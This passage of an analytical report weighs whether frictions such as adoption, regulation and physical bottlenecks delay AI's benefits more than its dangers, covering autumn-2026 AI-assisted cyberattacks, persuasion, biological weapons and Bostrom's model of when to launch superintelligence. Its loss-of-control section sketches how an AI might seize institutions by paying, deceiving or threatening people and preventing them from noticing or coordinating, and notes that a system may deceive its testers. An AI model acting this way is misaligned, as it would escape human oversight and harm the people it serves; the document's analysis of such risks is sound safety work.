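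The case is strongest as a point about evidence. For AI to become vastly more intelligent by improving itself, the returns to each improvement have to stay high through many rounds, and evidence from one period shows only that they were high then. As Harris explains, Thorstad makes this objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that small differences in intelligence produce at least proportionate differences in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people and helped to invent the computer. Even if the claim was true of Turing in the 1930s, it may not be true of every later step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that smarter designers would make computer hardware double in power faster, because it had kept doubling under roughly constant effort. In fact, the effort had grown enormously.

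Thorstad also uses a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and computers clearly didn't become 33 million times as intelligent. This is less damaging than it sounds, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. The lack of a natural unit for intelligence is a problem for both sides of the argument.

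Progress since 2024 has been much faster than Thorstad's reasons for doubt suggest. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and AI now seems to be speeding up its own development. But this evidence covers only a few years, and the argument about later rounds still holds. A commenter on Harris's summary fairly asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the event itself. A reasonable answer would be a large speed-up that lasted through many doublings of software efficiency without many more chips.

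Thorstad's case weakens forecasts of a short delay more than it weakens the belief that the effects will come eventually. Even if AI takes fifty years to become able to do nearly everything, it could still transform the economy afterwards.

### Multiplying the hurdles

Someone who thinks that no single hurdle is decisive may still worry about their number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, name ten things that all have to go right for AI to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. They estimate the chance of each, supposing that the earlier ones have gone right, and multiply:

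| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
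| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The multiplication is correct only if each number really takes the earlier successes into account. To see how much this matters, imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is extremely good at solving problems, and each hurdle has a 90% chance of falling. In the other, it is mediocre, and each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is would rightly give any single hurdle 60%, but multiplying the 60% figures gives the wrong answer:

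| Number of hurdles | Multiplying 60% each time | Actual chance of clearing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 5 | 8% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |

With ten hurdles, the product is almost 30 times too low. Each success makes it more likely that we are in the world with the capable AI, so the chance of success should rise to 75% for the second hurdle, 84% for the third, and nearly 90% for the later ones.

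Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they have avoided this problem. They raised their estimate for chips and power because a world close to success would build faster. They also raised the risks of regulation and war because capable AI would frighten governments, so links between hurdles can also lower the overall estimate. Nobody can check whether they adjusted enough. A world in which AI has already passed five hurdles is hard to imagine, so forecasters can easily judge the sixth by how difficult it looks today.

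Erdil and Besiroglu warn about the same mistake in their own list. If each objection they call "unlikely" has a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance, multiplying gives a 27% chance that none of the nine blocks it. They put the chance closer to one half because they think the objections share a common cause. If a very large number of intelligent machines working together can solve most problems, they will probably get around most of the bottlenecks too.

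The technical steps look different at the end of 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited AI's trouble with walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm as evidence that algorithms were missing something fundamental. Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars when they wrote, and has since expanded to more cities. AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. To illustrate the limits on learning, they described a chef who has to bake a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, where a program can check thousands of attempts, but the problem remains for soufflés and most physical work.

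Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's cost estimate has held up worst. They thought that the human brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 operations a second and that an AI as capable as a person might cost about $1 million an hour to run, though they allowed for a very wide margin of error. An H100 chip performs roughly 1e15 operations a second, so even at their lower figure, an AI would need 100,000 of them to match one worker. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equal to about 20 million H100s, could then have done the work of only 200 people. The chips plainly do much more work than that in software alone, although no AI can yet do everything a person can.

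If the first three steps each had a 90% chance and the other seven stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 8%. The chip estimate should probably rise as well, because an AI that is cheap to run also needs fewer chips. Raising that estimate to 90% would bring the total to about 15%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show how much the original result depended on a few technical judgments. Robots have changed less, and the five political and economic risks alone still leave only a 38% chance of success.

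Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are also less opposed to the delay-only view than their paper's title suggests, because they set a deadline of 2043 and think the same kind of AI is rather likely by 2100.

### What "only" leaves out

The argument that frictions only delay the effects of AI holds only if machines can eventually do all tasks, or so nearly all that the rest don't matter. Partial automation can still bring a large one-time rise in output, as Erdil and Besiroglu stress, and Davidson expects that growth could be very fast for a while before the remaining tasks slowed it. But if people permanently keep even a small share of essential tasks, friction lowers the long-run growth rate as well as delaying the gains.

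"Only a delay" could also mean five years or a hundred. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, fast but with a very long way to go. The essay predates most of the advances of the past two years, and its list of things AI can't do has shrunk, but we still can't work out an arrival date from speed alone. The length of the delay can also determine whether growth counts as explosive. If full automation raises world output 10,000-fold, growth averages 36% a year when the rise takes 30 years, 26% when it takes 40, and 12% when it takes 80. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible pace, which puts their 30% threshold for explosive growth between the 26% and 36% averages.

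Markets also change during a delay, so a late technology can enter a smaller market than the one it missed. The reactors that Georgia Power finished in 2024 had to compete with solar panels and cheap gas from fracking, neither of which was a serious rival when the American nuclear industry stalled around 1980. A long delay can also be useful, and Jones recommends using the extra years to prepare for the political effects of AI and for greater inequality.

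AI itself would be different after a delay. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that, in image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. If AI in general kept to that pace, which is far from certain, training a system of a given ability would take 180 to 10,000 times less computing after a ten-year delay. A government that held back a dangerous system for a decade might then face hundreds of organizations able to build it, instead of three or four.

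## Whether frictions hold back the benefits more than the dangers

A delay gives people time to prepare for the dangers of AI only if it delays the dangers too. In a 2023 essay for The Gradient, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang argued that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to clear the same hurdles as one that transforms the economy. They concluded that the most pressing harms are those that already exist or are close, such as bias and misuse. Charles Jones, by contrast, argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the dangers.

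### A chain with ten links

Suppose making a product takes ten essential steps. If AI becomes perfect at nine of them but nobody can do the tenth, there is no product. Stopping a factory that already works is easier, because breaking any one step is enough. Jones gives the examples of supply chains during the pandemic and the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips.

Most of the economy is more flexible than this, but much of the imbalance remains. With ten equally important tasks and the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the formula for output gives:

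| Change | Output (normal = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nine tasks become infinitely productive | 2.7 |
| One task becomes infinitely productive | 1.05 |
| One task falls to half its normal level | 0.86 |
| One task falls to a tenth | 0.26 |
| One task stops | 0 |

Perfecting one task raises output by 5%, while losing nine tenths of it cuts output by 74%. But the gain is permanent, and the loss lasts only until someone repairs the damage. A 74% loss lasting three days would reduce a year's output by about 0.6%. The imbalance therefore matters most when people can't repair the damage quickly, or at all.

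An attack is also a chain of steps. A thief has to get into a computer system, find something valuable, take it before anyone notices and turn it into money. If AI can do only the first step, the thief still needs people for the rest. Jones's argument works best where AI can do every step of an attack, or where attackers could already do the steps it can't.

Attackers can tolerate far more failure than most honest users. If an attack takes five steps and an AI has a 50% chance of managing each one, the attack succeeds only 3% of the time. No hospital would buy software that worked 3% of the time, but a criminal who can cheaply try a thousand targets would get about 30 victims. Narayanan considers unreliability a major reason for the slow adoption of AI agents, but it hinders attackers much less unless a failed attempt is likely to get them caught.

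### The hurdles that an attacker can ignore

Ramani and Wang's case rests on the number and variety of the hurdles, some of which are technical. In 2023 AI was bad at handling objects, and a lot of human knowledge is hard to write down. They borrow an example from the writer Dan Wang, who points out that a person with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe may still cook badly without experience. An AI that lacked such abilities would struggle to run an economy, and it would also be unable to threaten people in some ways.

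The other hurdles Ramani and Wang describe are social, and these are much less of a problem for an attacker. London still pays its Underground drivers close to twice the national median, though the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. A company that wants to run the trains with AI needs the agreement of the city and probably the union, but a hacker can try to stop the trains without it. Ramani and Wang also quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that AI is already illegal for most of the economy. Legal restrictions may hold back a law firm more than a criminal who is already willing to break the law.

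Part of the disagreement comes from how Ramani and Wang define transformative AI. They call AI transformative only once it has visibly raised productivity, which requires regulators, customers and managers to have accepted it, whereas a dangerous AI only has to be capable. They are probably right that an AI able to threaten humanity on its own could also transform the economy if people let it. In that case, both capabilities would take about as long to develop, but the benefits would need more years for adoption.

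The essay also points out that long-term real interest rates were low in 2023. If investors expected either great wealth or a catastrophe, they would have less reason to save, and rates would rise. Low rates are some evidence that investors expected neither soon, but they don't help determine which would come first.

### Four dangers

How much friction a danger meets depends largely on how much of the work lies outside a computer:

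| Danger | What it takes besides computing | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Very little, until the attacker wants to collect money | Low |
| Persuasion | People's attention | Low, but the effects vary a lot |
| Biological weapons | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | High |
| Loss of control over AI | Perhaps only people's cooperation, perhaps factories and power plants | Disputed |

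Cyberattacks provide the most evidence, and most of it comes from the autumn of 2026.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In 2025 many experts still thought that a lack of skill would hold AI-assisted attackers back. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that attacks on the most important infrastructure are very difficult because they involve many different tasks in unfamiliar systems. He added that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, which is a lot but not enough to change the world.

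Skill has since become less of an obstacle. According to Anthropic, which studies how criminals misuse its models, technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They now differ in "orchestration", or how well they coordinate their tools.

On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping people find software flaws at a remarkable rate, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

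Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements are consistent if the attackers were not using the newly discovered flaws. The agency said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explains that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and possible on a larger scale. The news site CyberScoop reports that the NCSC also thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

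That judgment is reassuring about what organizations can do, but they may not do it. The basic measures include keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important files, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Many organizations have known about these measures for years without taking them. They often got away with it, probably because human attackers didn't have time to try every badly protected network. That lack of time was a friction that protected careless organizations, and AI is removing it.

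On December 5 the FBI gave a similar warning about the United States. Hackers had been using AI since at least October for several stages of a break-in with little human involvement, and their targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

It is harder to tell how much damage the new attacks have done. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October. Most reported large increases, many of 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia saw three times as many attacks as in the previous October. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase, and Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents without any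 rise in severe ones. These firms count only what their customers report, and they have some interest in alarming people because they sell protection. The survey is better evidence that AI has made attacks more frequent than that it has made them more destructive.

The attackers also ran into a bottleneck. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single anecdote, but it is what the weak-link model would predict. AI had made break-ins plentiful, so dealing with the victims became the limiting step.

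The autumn's attacks therefore support Jones on timing, since AI has increased one kind of harm while its effect on economic growth is still hard to see. The attacks provide much less support for a fear of early catastrophe. The NCSC estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organizations almost $20 billion a year, or about half a percent of the country's output, and much of that has nothing to do with AI. Ramani and Wang had also expected misuse to come early, and this autumn's events are consistent with their view that a threat to humanity as a whole has many more obstacles to overcome.

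A successful attack on a power grid would be better evidence for the larger danger. In the June 2026 podcast episode *Our AI Future From Abundance to Apocalypse*, Jones named the electric grid and the financial system as targets to worry about. Britain and the European Union say Russia's security service attacked Poland's energy grid in December 2025. If it had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter. That would have been a disaster for Poland, but engineers can usually repair a grid within days or weeks, unless attackers destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

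### Persuasion

An AI that tries to persuade people needs no laboratory, and it can already reach anyone who uses a chatbot. It therefore faces very little technical friction, and the remaining obstacle is people's resistance to changing their minds. Measurements of that resistance vary widely.

In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

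The results suggest that AI can be very persuasive when someone listens to its case, but much less so when it slips arguments into conversations about other things. If so, the main friction is getting people's attention. A propagandist has to compete for it with everyone else, including charities and health campaigns that can use the same models.

### Biological weapons

Jones observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them, and worries that AI could give many people the ability to design a deadly virus. But an attacker would also have to make the virus, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks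 hurt nobody.

Ramani and Wang's point about recipes applies here. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of ordinary laboratory tasks, some with chatbots and others with only the internet. About 5% of the chatbot group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Today's models are far more capable than those tested, so the trial is weak evidence of what they could add, though it is better evidence of how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

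The claim that frictions slow the benefits and the dangers equally is closest to the truth in biology, because developing a drug and developing a weapon both take laboratory time. Robots that ran experiments cheaply would help with both, which is a good reason for laboratories to check who their customers are. But a drug developer then has to spend years on trials, which an attacker can skip because he does not care whether the product is safe.

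### Loss of control

The last case requires no human attacker. Jones compares a superintelligence to an alien spaceship near Pluto heading for Earth, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people could keep power forever over something more powerful than they are.

This danger could come before economic transformation, depending on what an AI would need to take power. If it needed its own mines, power plants and chip factories, it would have to wait until machines could do nearly all physical work, because if it got rid of people sooner, it would soon run out of electricity. How reassuring that is depends on how soon AI could become self-sufficient, and Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about that.

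But an AI might leave people in place and pay, deceive or threaten them into working for it. Some dictators have stayed in power for decades, though none could have run their country's power plants alone. On this path, an AI would mainly need to be good at hacking, persuasion and planning, so the physical frictions would delay it very little. It could also start inside an AI company, where no outside customer or regulator has to adopt anything first.

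People would still have some power in that situation, since they could stop working or switch off the data centers. But they would have to notice what was happening and agree on what to do, and a capable AI would have reason to prevent both. Nobody has good evidence about which path is more likely. Physical friction is a real obstacle to the most extreme outcome, AI replacing people altogether, but a much weaker safeguard against AI taking control of institutions people have already built.

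### Benefits that arrive quickly

Some benefits meet as little friction as the fastest dangers, such as cyberattacks, because in both cases AI can do the whole job on a computer. A programmer can use a new model on the day it comes out, and nobody needed permission to produce the autumn's mathematical proofs. A student can get an explanation, or a parent some medical advice, in the middle of the night.

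Fast access isn't always a benefit, though. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey a GPT-4 chatbot to use while they practiced mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Medical advice from a chatbot also often sends people back to a slower part of the system, such as a waiting list for scans, which the chatbot can't shorten.

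The quick benefits may already be larger than the quick harms. Stanford HAI's estimate of generative AI's value to American consumers equals about half a percent of the American economy. Cyberattacks cost Britain about the same share of its economy, but that figure covers all attacks, most of which criminals could have carried out without AI. The comparison is very rough and covers only harms that have already happened. Still, it suggests that Jones's claim is too broad if it means that dangers in general come before benefits. The claim is much stronger for the largest benefits, such as cures and rapid economic growth, which depend on many slow links.

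### Patches and vaccines

Friction can protect people by slowing attackers and leaving more time to build defenses. The same AI abilities are useful to attackers and defenders. In October, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites depend on. Some European governments took their sites offline while others hurried to install fixes. The response was expensive and disruptive, but better than letting criminals find the flaws first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists making systems harder to break into and detecting threats among the ways AI can help defenders.

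But defenders face frictions that attackers don't. A hacker who crashes a hospital's computers by mistake can move on to another target, while the hospital's staff have to make sure a fix won't stop the machines that keep patients alive. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says organizational politics hinders automated defense more than technology does. Departments have to agree on what an AI may change and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Chismon therefore expects the threat to grow while automated defense may struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

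A fix also doesn't protect a computer until it is installed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used this flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, because many computers still didn't have the fix. But rushing out updates can cause problems too. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a series of outages this November, which affected banks and American air traffic control, to companies and agencies rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks.

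Skilled people are also scarce. On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. AI may eventually do more of this work, and a program with fewer flaws is harder to attack. A guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI argues that automating security work often does the most harm before defenders adapt. If so, cyberattacks could become a smaller problem later even as AI gets better at them, but only if organizations install the fixes.

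Vaccines face more friction than software patches. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. The company then needed trials and factories, and the FDA authorized the vaccine in December, by which time the virus had killed about 300,000 Americans. AI could have saved little time on the design. It might help with manufacturing, but researchers still have to wait to see who gets sick in a trial, and regulators have to approve the vaccine, while the virus keeps spreading. Friction makes biological weapons hard to produce, but once someone has released one, most of the friction slows the defense.

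Governments can do some of the slow work in advance, such as storing protective equipment, building spare vaccine factories and agreeing on how to run emergency trials. How much time they have depends on the danger. Princeton (2026), summarizing a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a 75-year wait for explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. That holds only for risks that arise once growth becomes explosive, and Jones's own argument implies that some will arise earlier. Jones thinks spending $100 billion on AI safety, a third of a percent of American output, would be easy to justify, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should help pay for it, because AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they create.

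## How a delay changes the level of risk worth accepting

Extra years before AI becomes transformative give people time to make it safer. But about 62 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much danger might be worth accepting for that chance. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. An *impersonal* view would also count everyone who might live in the future.

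### The threshold if the benefits come at once

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence cured aging, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate, which gives about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now then gives people more years on average than never launching if

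(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

This result is extreme, and Bostrom does not present it as advice. The calculation leaves out the option of launching later, and it assumes that a gain of 1,360 years is worth 68 times as much as a gain of 20.

The threshold is much lower if AI adds only 20 years to the average life:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40

x < 1 − 40/60 = 33.3%

A permanent ceiling on what medicine can do therefore matters a lot, though less so if AI also made life much better. With the same 20 extra years, the threshold is 67% if life becomes twice as good and 93% if it becomes ten times as good. But some of that improvement would depend on the same weak links that hold back the economy.

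A limit on who gets the treatment works like a ceiling too. If only one person in ten received the 1,400 years, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be 25%.

### When longer life arrives late

In this model, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach enough people. A superintelligence could design better treatments and trials, but it would still face some of the same delays.

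The calculation below extends Bostrom's model to a case he does not model, in which the danger comes at launch and the longer life comes D years later. The extension and its results are this report's own.

People who survive the launch still face the old death rate of 1/40 for D years. A fraction e^(−D/40) of them live to see the treatments, which is 61% if D is 20 and 29% if D is 50. Those people then have 1,400 years ahead of them instead of 40. The life expectancy of someone who survives the launch is therefore

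L = 40 + (1,400 − 40) × e^(−D/40)

and launching gives people more years on average than never launching if

x < 1 − 40/L

With a gap of 20 years, L is 40 + 1,360 × 0.607, or about 865 years, and the threshold is 1 − 40/865, or 95%.

Many people also care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom's middle case discounts future years by 3% a year. Mathematically, this works like an additional death rate, because both make later years count for less in the same exponential way. The 40 years become 1/(1/40 + 0.03), or 18.2, and the 1,400 years become 1/(1/1,400 + 0.03), or 32.6. So

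L = 18.2 + 14.4 × e^(−0.055D)

and the threshold is 1 − 18.2/L. The results are:

| Years from launch to longer life | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year | AI adds only 20 years, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 61% | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 96% | 51% | 31% | 28% |
| 20 | 95% | 41% | 21% | 23% |
| 50 | 91% | 17% | 5% | 13% |

Without discounting, a gap of 50 years hardly changes the acceptable risk, because the treatment is worth so much to the 29% who live to receive it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same gap lowers the acceptable risk from 44% to 5%, because a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today. Whether slow trials and slow hospitals should make people more cautious about launching therefore depends heavily on how much they discount the future. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount years of life just because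 they come later, though plenty of people seem to discount their own.

The assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, which several readers called arbitrary, matters much less once we discount future years. At a 3% discount rate, increasing it to a million years would raise the threshold only from 44% to 45%. The delay matters far more than how long people live after it.

A gap also changes who has reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. At a 3% discount rate with no gap, someone with ten years left could accept a risk of 76%, while someone with sixty years left could accept 34%. With a 20-year gap, those figures fall to 19% and 17%. With a 50-year gap, the person with ten years left should be the more cautious one, because they are very unlikely to live to see the benefit.

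The threshold doesn't change if a friction postpones the launch and the benefits together. In the model, the people alive at the later launch also have 40 years left without the technology and 1,400 with it, so the threshold at launch is still 97%, or 44% with discounting. The same is true if a friction after launch delays the cures and the catastrophe equally. Until the danger arrives, people's lives are the same as they would have been without the launch, and whoever is still alive then faces the original gamble. If the danger comes 10 years after launch and the cures come 30 years after launch, the table's 20-year row applies.

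Frictions lower the acceptable risk only to the extent that they delay the benefits longer than the dangers. They probably delay new drugs longer than cyberattacks, but it is much harder to judge whether they delay the benefits longer than loss of control. Even if a friction delays everything equally, many people may die before the benefits arrive. At an annual death rate of 1/40, 39% of the people alive today would die during a 20-year delay.

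### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, when the system is safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. A risk that starts at p₀ is then p₀ × e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but also exposes everyone to another year of ordinary death. Setting the gain from waiting a little longer equal to the loss gives the risk at which it is best to launch:

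p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. That is far below the 97% threshold because the alternative to launching immediately is a safer launch later, not a world without the technology.

These are some of Bostrom's results without discounting, in years unless marked:

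| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 | 35.5 |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If safety improves very fast, the best wait is also short, because the work is soon done. The best wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. Discounting generally lengthens the wait. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% annual discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

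A delay in the benefit also lengthens the best wait before launch. In the extended model, the gap between launch and longer life lowers p* in the same proportion as it lowers the simple threshold. With an initial risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the best wait is 2.6 years if longer life comes at launch, 9.8 years if it comes 20 years after launch, and 24 years if it comes 50 years after. These figures assume that waiting does not shorten the gap. If governments used the time to speed up trials, a shorter wait could be best.

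The rule sets a level of risk, so the remaining wait gets shorter as safety research brings the risk closer to that level. One reader had worried that such a plan could never end, because each year there would be a new set of living people with 40 years left, and the model would imply another three-year wait for them.

### Frictions and chosen pauses

Safety research may go faster at some times than at others. Bostrom divides the time before launch into a period when nobody can build the system yet and a period when developers have it but have not released it widely. He expects the fastest progress early in the second period, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. The risk falls by almost half over those 16 months.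 At the 5% a year that he assumes in some scenarios for the first period, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80%, it is better to keep all five years and then pause for another 2.2.

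These rates are guesses, and the advice depends on them. The real system is certainly more informative than its predecessors, but a system able to deceive its testers might also be the hardest to study. The company that has it would probably be under the most pressure to release it.

If Bostrom is roughly right, it matters a lot where a friction acts:

| Friction | Period it mainly lengthens | What people gain from the extra time |
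|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips, power or money | Before the system exists | Safety research on weaker systems |
| Required safety tests, or liability for a release | Between building it and releasing it | Safety research on the real system |
| Clinical trials, licensing and slow adoption | After release | Little, unless the dangers also need adoption |

Most of today's strong frictions are in the first and last rows. Shortages of chips and power cause delay when, on Bostrom's assumptions, a year of delay is least valuable. Slow adoption causes delay after the decision that mattered has been made. It can still help if a company releases a system to a few customers first and learns from its mistakes, but only if people survive those mistakes.

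A shortage can also last into the middle period. A company without enough chips to serve all its customers may release its system gradually, which gives it more time to notice problems. But it will have fewer chips for safety experiments, and it may prefer to use them for paying customers.

A chosen pause has an advantage over a shortage because its length can depend on what researchers find, whereas a chip shortage ends when factories catch up, regardless of test results. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model by assuming that the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and that a system with a risk of 80% fails a test 80% of the time. The average risk is 50% before testing, about 20% after a single pass, and about 80% after a single failure. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

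On the other hand, nobody has to enforce a shortage. Bostrom lists many ways a deliberate pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push research into secret military programs, require so much surveillance that it leads toward totalitarianism, or become permanent when it was meant to be temporary. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to slow down and use up its own lead, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says such leads are only a few months long.

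Policies that governments adopt for other reasons can slow AI too. Bostrom mentions controls on chip exports, taxes on data centers and laws that make layoffs harder. Export controls and data center taxes mostly delay the creation of dangerous systems, though export controls do so only for some countries. Layoff restrictions mostly slow the use of systems already released, so they are more likely to hold back the benefits.

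Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to create a chip shortage on purpose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide ban on building more advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help make it safe.

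Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. They think present methods would almost certainly lead to disaster. Never launching is also the best choice in Bostrom's own model if the risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress, even though the model leaves out future generations. If safety research could remove 10% of the risk each year, the best choice in the same model would be to wait 16 years. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's research is making progress nearly that fast.

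### Inputs that pile up

A slowdown in one input can make later progress abrupt. Bostrom worries that if governments stopped the development of new AI models while hardware and algorithms kept improving, AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until someone could run a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer.

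The laboratory formula shows why this happens when inputs are poor substitutes. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, doubling the experiments raises output by 33% if the laboratory starts with normal amounts of both thinking and experiments. If the thinking has already grown a hundredfold while the experiments stayed the same, doubling the experiments nearly doubles output, because the laboratory can then use more of the extra thinking.

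A large stock of unused chips and software improvements could build up during a ban on training. If the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and software became three times as efficient each year, a company that resumed training after a five-year ban would have almost 24,000 times as much effective computing power as before. If only software improved, it would have about 240 times as much. Both figures are probably too high, because investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for new models, and researchers would find fewer improvements without large experiments. OpenAI's recent pretraining gains may be a mild example of such a jump, if they came from applying two years of saved-up research and computing at once.

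How much piles up during a delay depends on which input is scarce. A shortage of money slows chips, power stations and research together, so it leaves little waiting to be used. A ban on training runs, or a delay in finishing data centers for chips that companies already own, leaves much more. Governments could reduce the jump that follows by lifting a ban in steps, or by limiting chips and training at the same time. An abrupt change isn't always dangerous. If hundreds of good drugs were waiting for trials and regulators suddenly found a way to run the trials faster, most people would welcome the change.

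### Counting people who do not exist yet

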